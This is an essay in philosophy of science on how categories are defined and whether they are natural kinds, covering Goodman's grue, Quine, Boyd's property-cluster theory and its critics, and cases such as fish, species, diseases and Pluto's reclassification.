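Someone who has never smoked can identify ashtrays. They know that smokers need somewhere to drop ash and put out cigarettes, so they look for a dish that won't burn, perhaps with notches in the rim. They can recognize an unfamiliar kind, such as a pocket tin with a lid, see that a light plastic saucer would make a bad ashtray, and design a better one. A hotel manager who hates smoking and wants every ashtray out of the building also needs the category, and may apply it more carefully than the guests who smoke.

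To understand a category defined by a purpose, we need to know the purpose but not share it. A non-smoker can judge whether an ashtray is good, at least in the sense of serving smokers well, but that judgement doesn't give them any reason to want one.

This is easy partly because we can state the purpose of an ashtray in a sentence that also covers cases nobody has seen yet. It is harder when we can't state the purpose. Archaeologists have found more than a hundred hollow bronze objects with twelve faces, each with a round hole, in the north-western provinces of the Roman Empire. No surviving Roman text mentions them, and nobody knows what they were for. We can group them by their distinctive shape, but we can't tell a good one from a bad one, or say whether some plain wooden object did the same job. We may well share the Romans' purpose, if the objects were for measuring or for decoration,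 but that doesn't help when we don't know that this is what they were for.

In other cases the people who share a purpose are still around but can't state it fully. Most people can tell whether a chair is comfortable by sitting in it, but few could give a rule. A being with no body could measure the pressure on many sitters' backs and learn to predict which chairs they would like, but it would have to depend on their reports. Similarly, HMRC says there is no generally accepted definition of a cake or a biscuit but that the difference is "usually clear in practice". A foreigner could learn the difference from examples, but would need to ask British people about something as odd as a Jaffa Cake, where the members of a British tribunal could consult their own sense of the word.

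That is a practical advantage only as long as the insiders have a settled answer for the outsider to find, and sometimes they still have to work out what the category is for. Tobia and colleagues mention an earlier study about a man who paints for a living but cares only about the money. Participants agreed that in one sense he is an artist, but also that he isn't truly one. It is easy to check that he paints for a living, but whether he is a true artist depends on what art is supposed to achieve, which people who care about art have argued about for centuries. Someone with no interest in art could learn which painters the critics admire, and perhaps predict whom they will admire next. If the critics disagreed about the point of painting, this person would have no stake in the argument, but could still notice that a critic had contradicted himself or got the history wrong.

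## Projectible predicates, and whether mature science outgrows kinds

Someone who learns the word "cake" from examples has to apply it to cakes they haven't seen. Scientists similarly extend predicates from observed cases to new ones, but only some predicates, called projectible, support this. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect the next piece to conduct it too, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to expect the same of the man beside him. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave these examples in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he showed how hard it is to say what distinguishes projectible predicates from the rest.

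### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Goodman invented the word "grue". To define it, we pick a date in the future, such as 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if

- someone examines it before that date and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before that date and it is blue.

Suppose we have examined 100 emeralds and all of them were green. All of them were also grue, because we examined them before 2030. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both have 100 positive instances and no counterexamples. But the first implies that an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. No stone has to change colour, since the blue ones would have been blue all along.

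Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to explain why the 100 stones support one prediction and not the other. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university notes, presents the puzzle as a refutation of the natural-seeming idea that a generalization gains support from its instances. If that idea were right, we could define similar predicates to make the 100 stones equally good evidence that emeralds found after 2030 will be red, or transparent.

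One reply is that "grue" is a complicated word whose definition mentions a date, and that we should prefer simple predicates. Goodman answered by adding the word "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before 2030 and green otherwise.

| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before 2030 | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before 2030 | bleen | grue |

To teach "green" to people who grew up using "grue" and "bleen", we would have to say that it covers things that are grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. For them, "green" is the complicated word because its definition includes a date, so which predicates look simple depends on which words we start with.

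A spectrometer can't settle the argument over "green" and "grue". Saying that it detects green without a clock assumes that a reading of 530 nanometres is the same result in 2029 and 2031, and people who group things by "grue" would disagree about which results count as the same.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer is to prefer predicates with a longer history of use. We project a hypothesis when we adopt it after examining some but not all of its instances. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but make conflicting predictions, Goodman rejects the one with the less entrenched predicate. Translations share their entrenchment, so *vert* is as well entrenched as "green", and a new scientific term can inherit some entrenchment from older related terms.

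Past success can't explain why we trust "green" over "grue", because every correct prediction that an emerald would be green was also a correct prediction that it would be grue. The difference is that people actually made their predictions with "green". On Goodman's account, good induction therefore depends partly on the history of a practice. Taylor notes that this differs from an account based on usefulness, and credits the point to the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta.

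If a community had projected "grue" for centuries, then by Goodman's rule its members should expect blue emeralds after 2030. Critics may reasonably ask why the history of a language should be any guide to the colour of unmined stones. Goodman thought there was no higher standard to appeal to. In his view, we test rules of inference against the inferences we accept, and give up some of those inferences when they conflict with rules we are unwilling to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), philosophers later called this method reflective equilibrium.

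A long history can also entrench bad predicates. Astrologers have made predictions about people born under Leo for about two thousand years. Goodman's rule drops a hypothesis once a counterexample is found, but the predicate stays entrenched and astrologers can use it in new hypotheses. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* is one of several papers to conclude that entrenchment doesn't solve the puzzle. The theory also has difficulty with dogs and babies, who learn from experience without any history of using words.

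### Quine on similarity

*Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) connects grue with an older puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is a non-black non-raven, so it seems to be evidence that all ravens are black, though nobody would study ravens by collecting leaves. Quine responds to both puzzles by arguing that projectible predicates pick out kinds, and that neither non-ravens nor grue things form a kind.

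The members of a kind are presumably similar, but it is hard to say what similarity is. *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* observes that perfect duplicates seem clearly to belong to the same kind, but two cod aren't duplicates. Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Suppose any set of things, however odd, corresponds to a property. Ten objects form 1,024 sets, and any two of the objects belong together to exactly 256 of them. A cod therefore has as much in common with a kettle as with a haddock. To avoid this, we have to say that some properties matter more than others, which is what we wanted similarity to explain.

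Quine thinks we are born with a sense of similarity. In his example, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such tendency it couldn't learn anything, because every new thing would seem equally similar to the red circle. Insofar as this sense fits the regularities in nature, Quine supposes that natural selection produced it, since animals that generalized badly about food and predators left fewer descendants.

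This explains how dogs and babies can learn without words, but it doesn't fully solve Goodman's puzzle. Selection can't have favoured animals that expect green over animals that expect grue, because the two expectations agree until 2030. Quine's explanation of why induction works is also circular, because it uses biology, and biologists rely on induction. Quine accepts the circularity, since on his view philosophers have no standpoint outside science from which to justify induction.

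Scientists go on to revise the innate sense of similarity. Colour, for example, strongly affects that sense but matters little in physics. Quine also notes that scientists stopped classing whales and dolphins as fish and reclassified marsupial mice. Dupré denies that such discoveries correct the everyday categories.

Fish are not a clade with or without the whales, so zoologists who classify by ancestry have no more use for a category that excludes whales than for one that includes them. This makes the whale an awkward example for Quine, who suggested that zoologists might measure similarity by how closely animals share ancestors, and thought that fish without the whales would be a kind by such a measure.

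According to Quine, a mature branch of science "no longer needs an irreducible notion of similarity and kind". Bertrand Russell had proposed something similar in 1948. He thought natural kinds help us reach generalizations such as "dogs bark" but are only a temporary assumption on the way to more fundamental laws.

### Solubility, elements and species

We call a sugar lump soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Before chemists understood how things dissolve, this could only mean that the lump was the same kind of thing as other lumps that had dissolved. Chemists can now say what the lumps have in common. Water molecules have slightly positive and slightly negative ends, which attract parts of the sugar molecules strongly enough to pull the molecules away from one another. Students still learn that "like dissolves like", but also that the likeness is mostly in how charge is spread across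 the molecules. Solubility fits Quine's account well, although chemists often still have to measure a new drug's solubility because they can't calculate it reliably.

Elements are an even clearer case. An atom is gold if it has 79 protons, so nobody needs to compare it with a sample. Quine also sketched a way to measure the chemical similarity of two objects. Two molecules match if they contain the same elements in the same arrangement, and the similarity of two objects is the proportion of pairs that match when we take one molecule from each. By this measure, tea is more like pure water than seawater is, whatever people call them.

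Yet chemists didn't stop classifying substances by element once they could explain the elements. Sometimes they need finer categories as well. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight*, points out that phosphorus has at least ten forms, which fall into white, red and black groups. White phosphorus can catch fire by itself in air and red phosphorus doesn't, because their atoms are arranged differently, so chemists can explain these categories too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers doubt whether structure always determines what a chemical substance is. Hendry defends the view that it does, but with a pluralist account of structure.

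Species fit Quine's account less neatly. Charles Darwin argued that the true basis of classification was common descent, which naturalists had been looking for without realizing it. Biologists who follow him don't need an unexplained notion of resemblance, but they use several explained relations, which sometimes group the same bears differently. They also haven't found anything that all members of a species share and nothing else has. Hacking recalls that when philosophers were writing about the essence of tigers in the 1970s, many people expected molecular biologists to find it in DNA within a few years.

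These cases support a modest version of Quine's claim. As a science develops, its practitioners rely less on resemblances they can't explain. But chemists and biologists still use kinds and have often added new ones.

### Hacking's case against a class of natural kinds

Hacking accepts that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that any class, precise or vague, deserves to be called the class of natural kinds. Philosophers' usual examples have included tigers, lemons, gold, multiple sclerosis, heat and the colour yellow, and Hacking doubts that these have anything useful in common. They differ even in their logic, since the kind *horse* has individual horses as members, but it isn't clear what the members of phosphorus are. They could be atoms, but white phosphorus is a particular arrangement of atoms, so a single atom can't be a member of white phosphorus.

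Philosophers have offered definitions of natural kinds that exclude one another's best examples. Brian Ellis counts electrons and the emission of photons as natural kinds, but not species. Michael Ghiselin argues that each species is an individual, with particular animals as its parts, and that the natural kinds are ranks such as species and genus. Richard Boyd defines a kind by a cluster of properties that are kept together by causes. His account fits horses better than phosphorus, which is so reactive that it hardly ever occurs in pure form outside factories. Hacking suggests deleting every mention of natural kinds from any helpful discussion of a science, and predicts that the result will be clearer.

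Biologists disagree about what a species is, but most of them still think there are species, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a category is empty. Hacking's better argument is that the examples of natural kinds are too different for a single account to cover. Magnus's definition avoids part of this problem by tying each kind to a domain of enquiry, so that horses and phosphorus can both qualify without resembling each other. Hacking could reply that "natural kind" then means little more than a category some science needs, though that may be all we should want it to mean.

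Hacking also argues that induction doesn't depend on kinds found in nature. It works best with artifacts, because people make them to behave reliably. Someone who has used one ballpoint pen knows what to expect of the next without having to look for an essence of pens.

### Are some properties natural in themselves?

David Lewis thought that Goodman and Quine had given up too much. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed that a small number of properties are perfectly natural, meaning that things that share them resemble each other regardless of anyone's interests or language. The most likely candidates are properties from physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green isn't perfectly natural, since green things differ physically, but it is more natural than grue, whose definition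 would have to include definitions of both green and blue as well as a date.

Theodore Sider extends the idea in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He imagines a universe full of fluid, half of it red and half blue, with a flat boundary between them. Some people ignore this boundary and divide the fluid along a diagonal, using the invented words "bred" and "rue". Sider thinks that even if everything they say about bred and rue fluid is true, they are making a mistake, because their words don't match the structure of their world.

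In *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018), Dasgupta argues that Lewis, Sider and other realists owe us a reason to prefer natural properties. Suppose a community groups emeralds as grue, and we tell its members that green is more natural. If they ask why they should care, it isn't enough to repeat that green has a special status. Lewis had made a similar complaint about David Armstrong's theory of laws, saying that people don't get strong arms by being called "Armstrong".

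A realist might answer that natural properties lead to better predictions, but the predictions are equally good before 2030. If the community then finds green emeralds where it expected blue ones, the failed prediction gives its members a reason to change their practice, whether or not they believe in natural properties. A realist could instead say that trying to describe the world in its own terms is simply part of inquiring well, just as trying to believe truths is. Dasgupta finds the available answers unsatisfactory and takes this as a reason to return to something like Goodman's view, on which people impose their categories on a world that has none built in.

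I think the demand is fair, but it may be hard to limit. If we must explain why anyone should care about natural properties, we might also have to explain why anyone should care about true beliefs, and few people would reject truth because that was hard to explain. Realists can also say that Lewis's proposal is still useful even if Dasgupta is right, because it could identify which resemblances are objective and leave open whether we ought to care about them.

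### What would be left for folk categories

If Quine is right, folk categories such as fish, red and vegetable are conveniences. Cooks and drivers can keep using them to say true things. But a finished theory of fish muscle would explain why cod spoils quickly by describing its proteins and the bacteria on it, without using the word "fish". Everyday generalizations would be shortcuts to results that scientists could reach in other terms.

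Some working sciences may never reach that stage. Hacking's favourite example of an everyday kind is mud, and he recalls that the oil rigs where he once worked always had a mud engineer. The example is weaker than it looks, because drilling mud is usually a fluid that engineers mix to a chosen density and thickness, so they have replaced the everyday notion with measurements. Farmers who judge by eye whether a field is too muddy to plough may have no reason to do the same.

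A finished theory would also have to cover people. To explain why drivers stop at certain lights, or why shops sell sharks and salmon at the same counter, a psychologist would have to describe how people group lights and animals. "Red" and "fish" would then appear in the theory as names for human ways of sorting things, but not in its explanations of the lights or animals themselves.

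## Property clusters held together by causes, and their fit to purposes

Someone who has examined a few dozen cats can predict a great deal about the next one, even though biologists have found nothing that all cats have and all other animals lack. Quine expected scientists to rely less on resemblances like those among cats as their sciences matured. Richard Boyd argued that some resemblances are good guides to prediction because causes keep producing them. He first set out this account in 1988 while defending moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. According to *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon, 2015), Boyd's view was becoming the standard account of natural kinds in the philosophy of science.

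### What cats have in common

Boyd calls property clusters held together by causes homeostatic property clusters, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady.

- Certain properties tend to occur together.
- Something causes them to occur together. Boyd calls this a mechanism, but uses the word loosely for anything that has this effect.
- A member need not have all the properties, and there may be none that every member has.

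Cats typically have four legs, a tail and retractable claws, cannot taste sugar, and break down paracetamol poorly. Many Manx cats have no tail, and a cat that loses a leg is still a cat. Ereshefsky and Reydon attribute the similarities among dogs to shared ancestry, similar development and similar surroundings, and the same causes keep cats alike.

These causes also explain why we can learn about cats we haven't seen from cats we have. A vet who knows that paracetamol has poisoned several cats should expect it to poison the next one, because that cat inherited its liver chemistry from the same ancestors. No such cause links the men in Goodman's example, so finding that one is a third son gives no reason to expect that the man beside him is too.

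Boyd leaves the definition of a kind open to revision. Biologists may discover that a property they had included doesn't belong with the others. They may also find animals that have only some of the properties, such as the offspring of house cats and Scottish wildcats, and there may be no fact about whether these are house cats. The cluster can also change as the species evolves.

Some philosophers have extended the account to particular diseases. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) argues that the process by which a disease damages the body is a mechanism that holds together its symptoms, its response to treatment and its likely course. In scurvy, for example, a lack of vitamin C causes exhaustion, bleeding gums and wounds that won't heal, and supplying the vitamin relieves them all. This account addresses what makes scurvy one disease and not several, but not what makes a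 condition a disease at all.

### Natural for a field of inquiry

Boyd also held that a category is natural relative to a field. His accommodation thesis is, roughly, that a category is natural for a field when it fits the causal structure that the field's inferences rely on. Ecologists, for example, sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort them by descent. Someone predicting how many voles will survive in a meadow has reason to group cats with hawks, while someone studying the evolution of fur has reason to group cats with voles.

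This makes kinds both real and relative to interests. The field's interests determine which questions its members ask, and the causes determine which categories help answer them. Boyd wrote that natural kinds are features of "the ways in which that practice engages with the rest of the world".

A category can therefore turn out to be empty, as with satanic ritual abuse. Franklin-Hall gives the example of hysteria, a supposed disease in which not having children gave women delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath. Childlessness doesn't cause this cluster of symptoms, so there was no such disease.

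Boyd's standard is stricter than Taylor's. Taylor would accept the school photographer's rows because they serve the photographer's purpose, but Boyd would ask what the rows help anyone to infer. Boyd does allow that practical disciplines, like sciences, may have kinds, so the two views are closer than they look. The Maya farmers' soil categories seem to qualify, since a soil's texture and drainage affect which crops will grow in it.

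Boyd considered this a form of realism. Franklin-Hall classes it as anti-realism because it implies that the natural kinds would have been different if scientists had pursued different projects. The dispute is partly about the word "realism", since both can accept that the causes exist regardless of what we think and that we partly determine which groupings count as natural kinds.

### One mechanism or two?

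Many philosophers liked Boyd's account because it seemed to offer a middle way between essences and mere convention. The members of a kind could vary, and the mechanism would still determine the kind's boundaries. In 2009 the philosopher Carl Craver argued that mechanisms can't do this alone, because people's perspectives and conventions affect where they draw the line between one mechanism and another.

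Diabetes can be treated as one category or two, depending on how specifically we describe its cause. In type 1, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. In type 2, the body responds poorly to insulin and can't make enough to compensate. Both types raise blood sugar because insulin doesn't lower it enough, but they differ in why it doesn't. A doctor treating the damage that high blood sugar does to the eyes can often treat both groups alike, but a researcher who hopes to prevent the disease has to separate them. It is also unclear what to count as part of each mechanism. The mechanism of type 2 could include only the pancreas and the tissues that respond to insulin, or it could also include the patient's diet.

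Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, explains a further problem that Craver raised. On Boyd's account, your liver cells and mine belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains the properties of both. But then we need to know what makes two mechanisms the same kind. If the answer is that another mechanism of a single kind maintains them, the same question arises about that mechanism. One reply is that the series might end in something with an essence, such as a particular molecule, but Slater doubts that it always does, because biological mechanisms vary as much as the cells and organisms they are supposed to explain.

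I think Craver's argument is sound, but it weakens the hope for a middle way more than it weakens the accommodation thesis. Someone who thinks kinds are relative to a field can accept that the field's questions also help determine what counts as a single mechanism. But whether a patient's immune system has destroyed their insulin-producing cells doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, so a doctor can still put the patient in the wrong group.

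### Slater's stable clusters

Slater proposes leaving out the mechanism as unnecessary, since some kinds seem to have none. Up quarks, which help make up protons and neutrons, all have the same charge, spin and mass, and it may simply be a law of nature that these properties go together.

A mechanism isn't sufficient either. Slater gives the example of the thermostat in his guest room, a standard homeostatic mechanism that keeps the temperature steady only while it has power. He could build a robot to switch it back on whenever it failed, but the robot could fail too. His guests want a steady temperature, and scientists similarly want a kind's properties to stay together reliably. So Slater requires only a stable cluster, whose properties would still occur together if circumstances changed in various ways. He treats being a natural kind as a status that things can have, and that status helps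 explain why we can make inferences about them.

This covers quarks as well as cats, and it avoids the regress because it doesn't require classifying mechanisms. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, object that it is too thin to account for some of the inferences scientists make. The cat example suggests why. Someone who knows only that cats reliably react badly to paracetamol can predict what it will do to the next cat, but knowing that cats lack a working version of a particular liver enzyme also lets them predict trouble with other drugs that the enzyme normally helps clear, before any cat has taken them.

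Slater could say that the missing enzyme is another property in the cluster, but the vet's prediction relies on what the enzyme does, not merely on its absence occurring with the other properties. Onishi and Serpico also examine a proposal to replace mechanisms with networks of causes, drawn as graphs. They argue that this brings human interests back in, presumably because somebody has to decide which causes to include. Leaving out the causes may therefore lose some inferences, but a philosopher who includes them has to accept Craver's point about human interests.

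### Scientific kinds that don't fit

Ereshefsky and Reydon think an account of natural kinds should match the classifications of successful sciences, and they object more broadly that Boyd's account leaves out many kinds scientists use. Their main examples are bacteria, functional kinds and groups whose members differ in regular ways.

Microbiologists have long sorted bacteria partly by mixing DNA from two samples and measuring how well the strands pair up. They usually count the bacteria as one species if the result is 70 per cent or more, and they later matched the threshold of 95 per cent identity to this older test. Ereshefsky and Reydon say that microbiologists want groups that are stable and easy to identify, and assume nothing about what causes them. If so, the example is a problem for Boyd but not for Slater. Microbiologists chose 70 per cent because it is roughly where similarity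 in DNA and similarity in other traits tend to coincide, so they were looking for a cluster of properties even if they had no interest in its causes.

Functional kinds are harder to fit into either account. Cats, spiders and sharks are all predators, but the philosopher Elliott Sober suggests that predators have too little else in common to form a cluster. Genes raise a similar problem. One stretch of DNA can help make several products, and a single product can depend on several separate stretches, so biologists often identify a gene by what it does.

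Members of a species differ in regular ways as well as resembling one another. A caterpillar looks nothing like a butterfly, and male and female mammals differ in anatomy and behaviour. Boyd suggested that the cluster can include conditional properties, such as having a certain feature if male. Ereshefsky and Reydon reply that no biological mechanism supports the claim that a female duck would have a green head if she were male. Their example is a poor one, because a female mallard whose ovary stops working often does grow a drake's plumage. Still, it would be odd to define a species by listing what each member would be like if it were of another sex or at another stage of life.

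Boyd's account also accepts some kinds that some biologists reject. If two unrelated lineages came to be similar enough, Boyd could count them as one species, but taxonomists who classify by descent would not. Kitcher's reappearing whiptail lizards are an example. Biologists disagree about such cases, so they are weaker evidence against Boyd than Ereshefsky and Reydon suggest.

The most direct reply to these examples is that Boyd's account need not cover every natural kind. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that being a property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. On this view, some natural kinds are causally maintained clusters, but that isn't what makes them natural kinds. "Predator" could be a natural kind for ecology, on Magnus's own definition, if ecologists need it to explain and predict, whether or not predators form a cluster.

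Ereshefsky and Reydon prefer a different standard. They ask three things of a classification:

- The rules for sorting things must serve the aims of the people who classify.
- It must be possible to test either those aims or those rules against evidence.
- The classification must do better than its rivals, or at least no worse, at producing new and successful groupings.

Biologists once classified two kinds of fruit fly as a single species because they look alike. Checking which flies interbreed showed that they were two species, so sorting by interbreeding worked better than sorting by appearance.

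These conditions resemble Taylor's tests but add a requirement for testing. Their weakness is that they depend on what counts as "successful". Sorting bacteria by the year they were first described would also give stable, easily checked groups. If that isn't a natural classification, it's presumably because we can infer almost nothing about the bacteria from the year. That explanation relies on Boyd's idea that kinds are for making inferences, which Ereshefsky and Reydon criticized as too narrow.

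### Categories for many different inquirers

If natural kinds depend on our aims, odd aims might produce odd kinds. Franklin-Hall imagines people whose only aim is to pick out a group made up of three ceiling fans and a particular geranium. On a simple pragmatist view, natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims, so that group would be a natural kind if this were our only aim.

Limiting the aims to accurate description, explanation and prediction rules out the geranium, and Franklin-Hall reads both Boyd and Magnus as taking roughly this view. But some scientific interests would still produce unfamiliar kinds. Animals of different species that live in the same place can have similar tooth wear because they eat similar food. If scientists had cared only about such features, their natural kinds would have cut across species.

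This is why Franklin-Hall identifies natural kinds with categorical bottlenecks. These are categories that serve actual inquirers well and also serve most of their "neighbours" well, even if they aren't the best possible categories for each of them. Neighbours are possible inquirers with somewhat different scientific aims and mental abilities. An inquirer who shares all our aims but has no interest in wombats is a close neighbour, while one who cares only about how fast animals move relative to one another is farther away.

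Different aims can lead to the same category for two reasons. First, properties cluster, so inquirers interested in different properties of cats will often end up with the same group of animals. Second, some things play many roles. Nerve cells help to explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so inquirers who want to explain different behaviour will all need the category of nerve cells.

Franklin-Hall objects to the realist view that the world has natural kinds whatever anyone's aims are. Franklin-Hall argues that scientists' priorities influence their categories, and that if the true kinds don't depend on us at all, it would be remarkable luck for our priorities to have led us to them. If chemists had cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge, they might have classified them by density and been just as successful by their own standards. This objection is serious for anyone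 who thinks there is a single correct list of kinds, but less so for a realist who thinks there are very many, since finding some of them takes little luck. That realist, however, has to explain why the geranium and the fans aren't also real kinds.

On Franklin-Hall's definition, a category is either natural or not, because neighbours are inquirers within some threshold of closeness to us. But nothing in the world fixes the threshold, and Franklin-Hall accepts that we set it. If we include more distant inquirers, fewer categories will serve most of them. We can therefore also ask how natural a category is, since it can serve a few kinds of inquirer or very many.

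Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, accounts for degrees of naturalness more directly, by equating a kind's naturalness with how projectible it is. This doesn't require imaginary inquirers, but it treats a category that supports many predictions as highly natural even if hardly anyone would want to make them. Franklin-Hall would count that against it. In Franklin-Hall's view, classifications take a lot of work, so we should prefer those that scientists with other priorities could inherit. People who would rather steer future scientists towards particular questions might choose a different standard, so values still help decide what "natural" should mean.

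### Gold, cats, fish and weeds

Gold is a strong example of a natural kind on Franklin-Hall's account. Chemists, geologists, electrical engineers and astronomers all need the category, and each can rely on the others' findings about it. An inquirer who cared only about density would have less use for it, since tungsten is almost exactly as dense, but someone with such narrow interests would be a distant neighbour of actual inquirers.

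Cats also do well, though not quite as well. Vets, geneticists and ecologists who study birds on small islands all need the category. Its edges are blurred, and some researchers would prefer a broader one. Lions and tigers, like house cats, lack a certain liver enzyme, so someone who studied only that enzyme would want a category covering the whole cat family.

Fish come somewhere in the middle. Franklin-Hall notes that a biologist impressed by how useful body shape is for studying swimming might take groupings by shape to be natural kinds, but that a wider survey of scientific aims would favour grouping by descent. A category based on swimming would also include dolphins, which the ordinary category excludes. The ordinary category would still be useful to a food scientist. Water supports a fish's weight, so its flesh needs little of the tough tissue that holds a cow's muscles together, which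 helps explain why most fish cook quickly. These causes hold part of the cluster together, but they matter to fewer inquirers than the causes that keep cats alike.

Whether weeds form a cluster held together by causes depends on the sense of the word. To a gardener, a weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a poppy can be a weed in a wheat field and not in a flower bed. Someone who didn't care about crops would have no use for this category, except to predict what gardeners will pull up. But botanists also use the word for plants that do well on disturbed ground, typically because they grow fast and produce many seeds. These plants share such traits because disturbed ground favours them, and anyone studying how plants recolonize land after a flood or fire would want a word for these plants, whether or not anyone minded them.

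## What decided whether each category was kept

Gardeners keep the word "weed" because it is useful to them, regardless of how botanists treat it. The table compares the six cases by what researchers found, what people use the category for, who decided whether to keep it, and what happened.

| Category | What researchers found | Main uses | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Two real groups: bodies that can clear their orbits, and round bodies | Teaching, naming, studying planetary systems | IAU members, by vote | Revised; some planetary scientists keep a wider sense |
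| Fish | Not a clade | Cooking, fishing, trade | Ordinary speakers; courts, where a law used the word | Dropped from theory only |
| Species | Several ways of grouping, which usually agree | Biology, protecting wildlife | Taxonomists; Congress, for the Endangered Species Act | Kept, with several technical senses and a broader legal one |
| Disease | Clear failures of function, but also risks that rise smoothly | Treatment, insurance, excusing conduct | Medical associations and expert panels | Kept, with a boundary that has moved several times |
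| Colour | Groupings such as red matter little to physics apart from human vision | Telling things apart | Ordinary speakers | Kept |
| Artifacts and foods | Purpose and local convention draw most boundaries | Whatever the things are for; taxation | Makers and users; courts and tribunals in tax cases | Kept, with judges settling odd items |

None of the six categories lost its everyday use because scientists dropped it, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scientists clearly dropped only one of them. Biologists stopped treating fish as a formal group, and cooks and fishmongers kept using the category. Astronomers, biologists and doctors still use "planet", "species" and "disease", and "chair" was never a scientific category.

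People seem readier to take something out of a category on an expert's word than to give up the category. They stopped calling whales fish, most schoolbooks now leave Pluto off the list of planets, and many people stopped calling homosexuality an illness after psychiatrists did.

### Who decided, and for whom

Official bodies ruled on categories when something depended on having one answer, such as a tax, a name or the protection of an animal. Nobody votes on what counts as red, because two people who disagree about whether a scarf is red or orange usually don't need to settle it.

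These bodies also had limited authority. The IAU (2006) described its resolution as the definition for "the IAU usage" of "planet". The California judges who counted bumblebees as fish were interpreting one statute, and HMRC decides what counts as a cake only for tax purposes.

The votes in Prague were largely about names. The IAU's draft of 16 August 2006 counted twelve planets, but it set apart eight "classical planets" that dominate the Solar System and put Pluto in a new class of "plutons". Eight days later, the members separated the same eight bodies from the rest. They rejected a proposal to insert "classical" before "planet" in the new definition, which would have made dwarf planets a second kind of planet. According to the IAU, 91 members voted for this, and so many voted against it that the votes against were not counted. A proposal to call bodies like Pluto "plutonian objects" failed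 by 183 votes to 186.

In most of the cases, including "planet", "disease", "water" and "fruit", a word acquired a technical sense alongside its everyday one. Colour comes closest to an exception, since the Standard Observer measures what people already call red. Lawyers created some of the splits, as with "fish" and "species". It isn't always clear which sense is the scientific one, since Metzger and colleagues regard the IAU's definition of "planet" as the folk one.

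Ereshefsky wanted to go further and replace "species" with several new words. Slater's *Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds* describes a dilemma that the philosopher Matthew Barker poses for such proposals. If biospecies, ecospecies and phylospecies share something that interests biologists generally, there is reason to keep a general word for them. If they don't, it is unclear why each deserves a place on the list. De Queiroz's separately evolving lineages are a plausible candidate for what they share, which may help explain why "species" has survived in biology as well as in law.

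### Found or made up

People's interests led them to pick out groupings that already existed, such as planets and particular species like the brown bear. Interests did much more to create the category of ashtrays, and California's legal category of fish, which includes snails, is almost entirely invented. The ordinary category of fish falls in between, because cod and haddock really are alike but ordinary speakers chose to leave out the tetrapods.

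Diseases fall at different points on this scale, since type 1 diabetes was there to be discovered but a committee had to choose the threshold for high blood pressure.

Scientists also keep some categories that they don't believe they discovered. Haber, Berensen and Cooper report in *A Conventional View* that many biologists regard ranks above species, such as genus and family, as "mere conventions" with no theory behind them. Slater gives examples from laboratory work, such as a clean run of an apparatus or samples that must be stored at minus 70 degrees. A laboratory couldn't work without such categories, so it would be odd to call them arbitrary, even though they aren't natural kinds.

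Franklin-Hall judges a category by whether it would serve inquirers with many different aims. Particular species do well. Franklin-Hall mentions that they are needed for bird-watching, predicting the spread of animals that carry disease, and explaining genetic changes in populations. The two groups of planets and the clearer diseases do fairly well too. Red and the 130 threshold for blood pressure would be useful mainly to someone who studied or treated human beings. Leviticus's division of animals into pure and impure does badly because it serves little besides religious law.

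But this standard is a poor guide to which categories people keep. Red does badly on it, and nobody proposes to give it up. Many people still decide what to eat by the division in Leviticus. A category seems to stay in use as long as many people still have one purpose that it serves. Serving many aims matters more for whether strangers with other purposes would arrive at the same category.

### Pluto and the platypus

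Basri and Brown wrote that, in deciding about Pluto, "either tradition or logical consistency must be abandoned". Slater (2017), in *Pluto and the platypus*, disagrees. Astronomers could consistently have kept Pluto as a planet by accepting perhaps a few thousand more planets. Tradition explains why they were slow to reclassify Pluto, but it doesn't justify the delay.

Slater also denies that astronomers *discovered* that Pluto isn't a planet. They discovered that Pluto had many neighbours like it, and then had to choose between a short list of planets and a very long one. Slater doesn't think the choice was arbitrary, because norms guide how scientists classify things. These norms aren't true or false, but people can defend them by showing that they serve the aims of classification. Slater tentatively suggests two such norms.

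The first is to avoid lonely categories, meaning those with hardly any members. In 1930 the astronomer V. M. Slipher described Pluto as neither a comet nor an asteroid, and planet was the only other category astronomers had for it. Naturalists had a similar problem with the platypus, which has fur but lays eggs and has a venomous spur. The French naturalist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire doubted that its glands produced milk. Even after others had shown that they did, naturalists could have put the platypus and the echidna, which also lays eggs, in a class of their own. Slater suggests that they didn't because a category is supposed to convey information, and one with so few members conveys little.

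On this account, the discovery of the Kuiper Belt allowed astronomers to reclassify Pluto by revealing similar objects, but it didn't force them to. If zoologists found several new relatives of the elephant, nobody would stop classifying elephants as mammals. Slater adds that "Kuiper Belt object" may describe only an object's location, as "Siberian megafauna" does.

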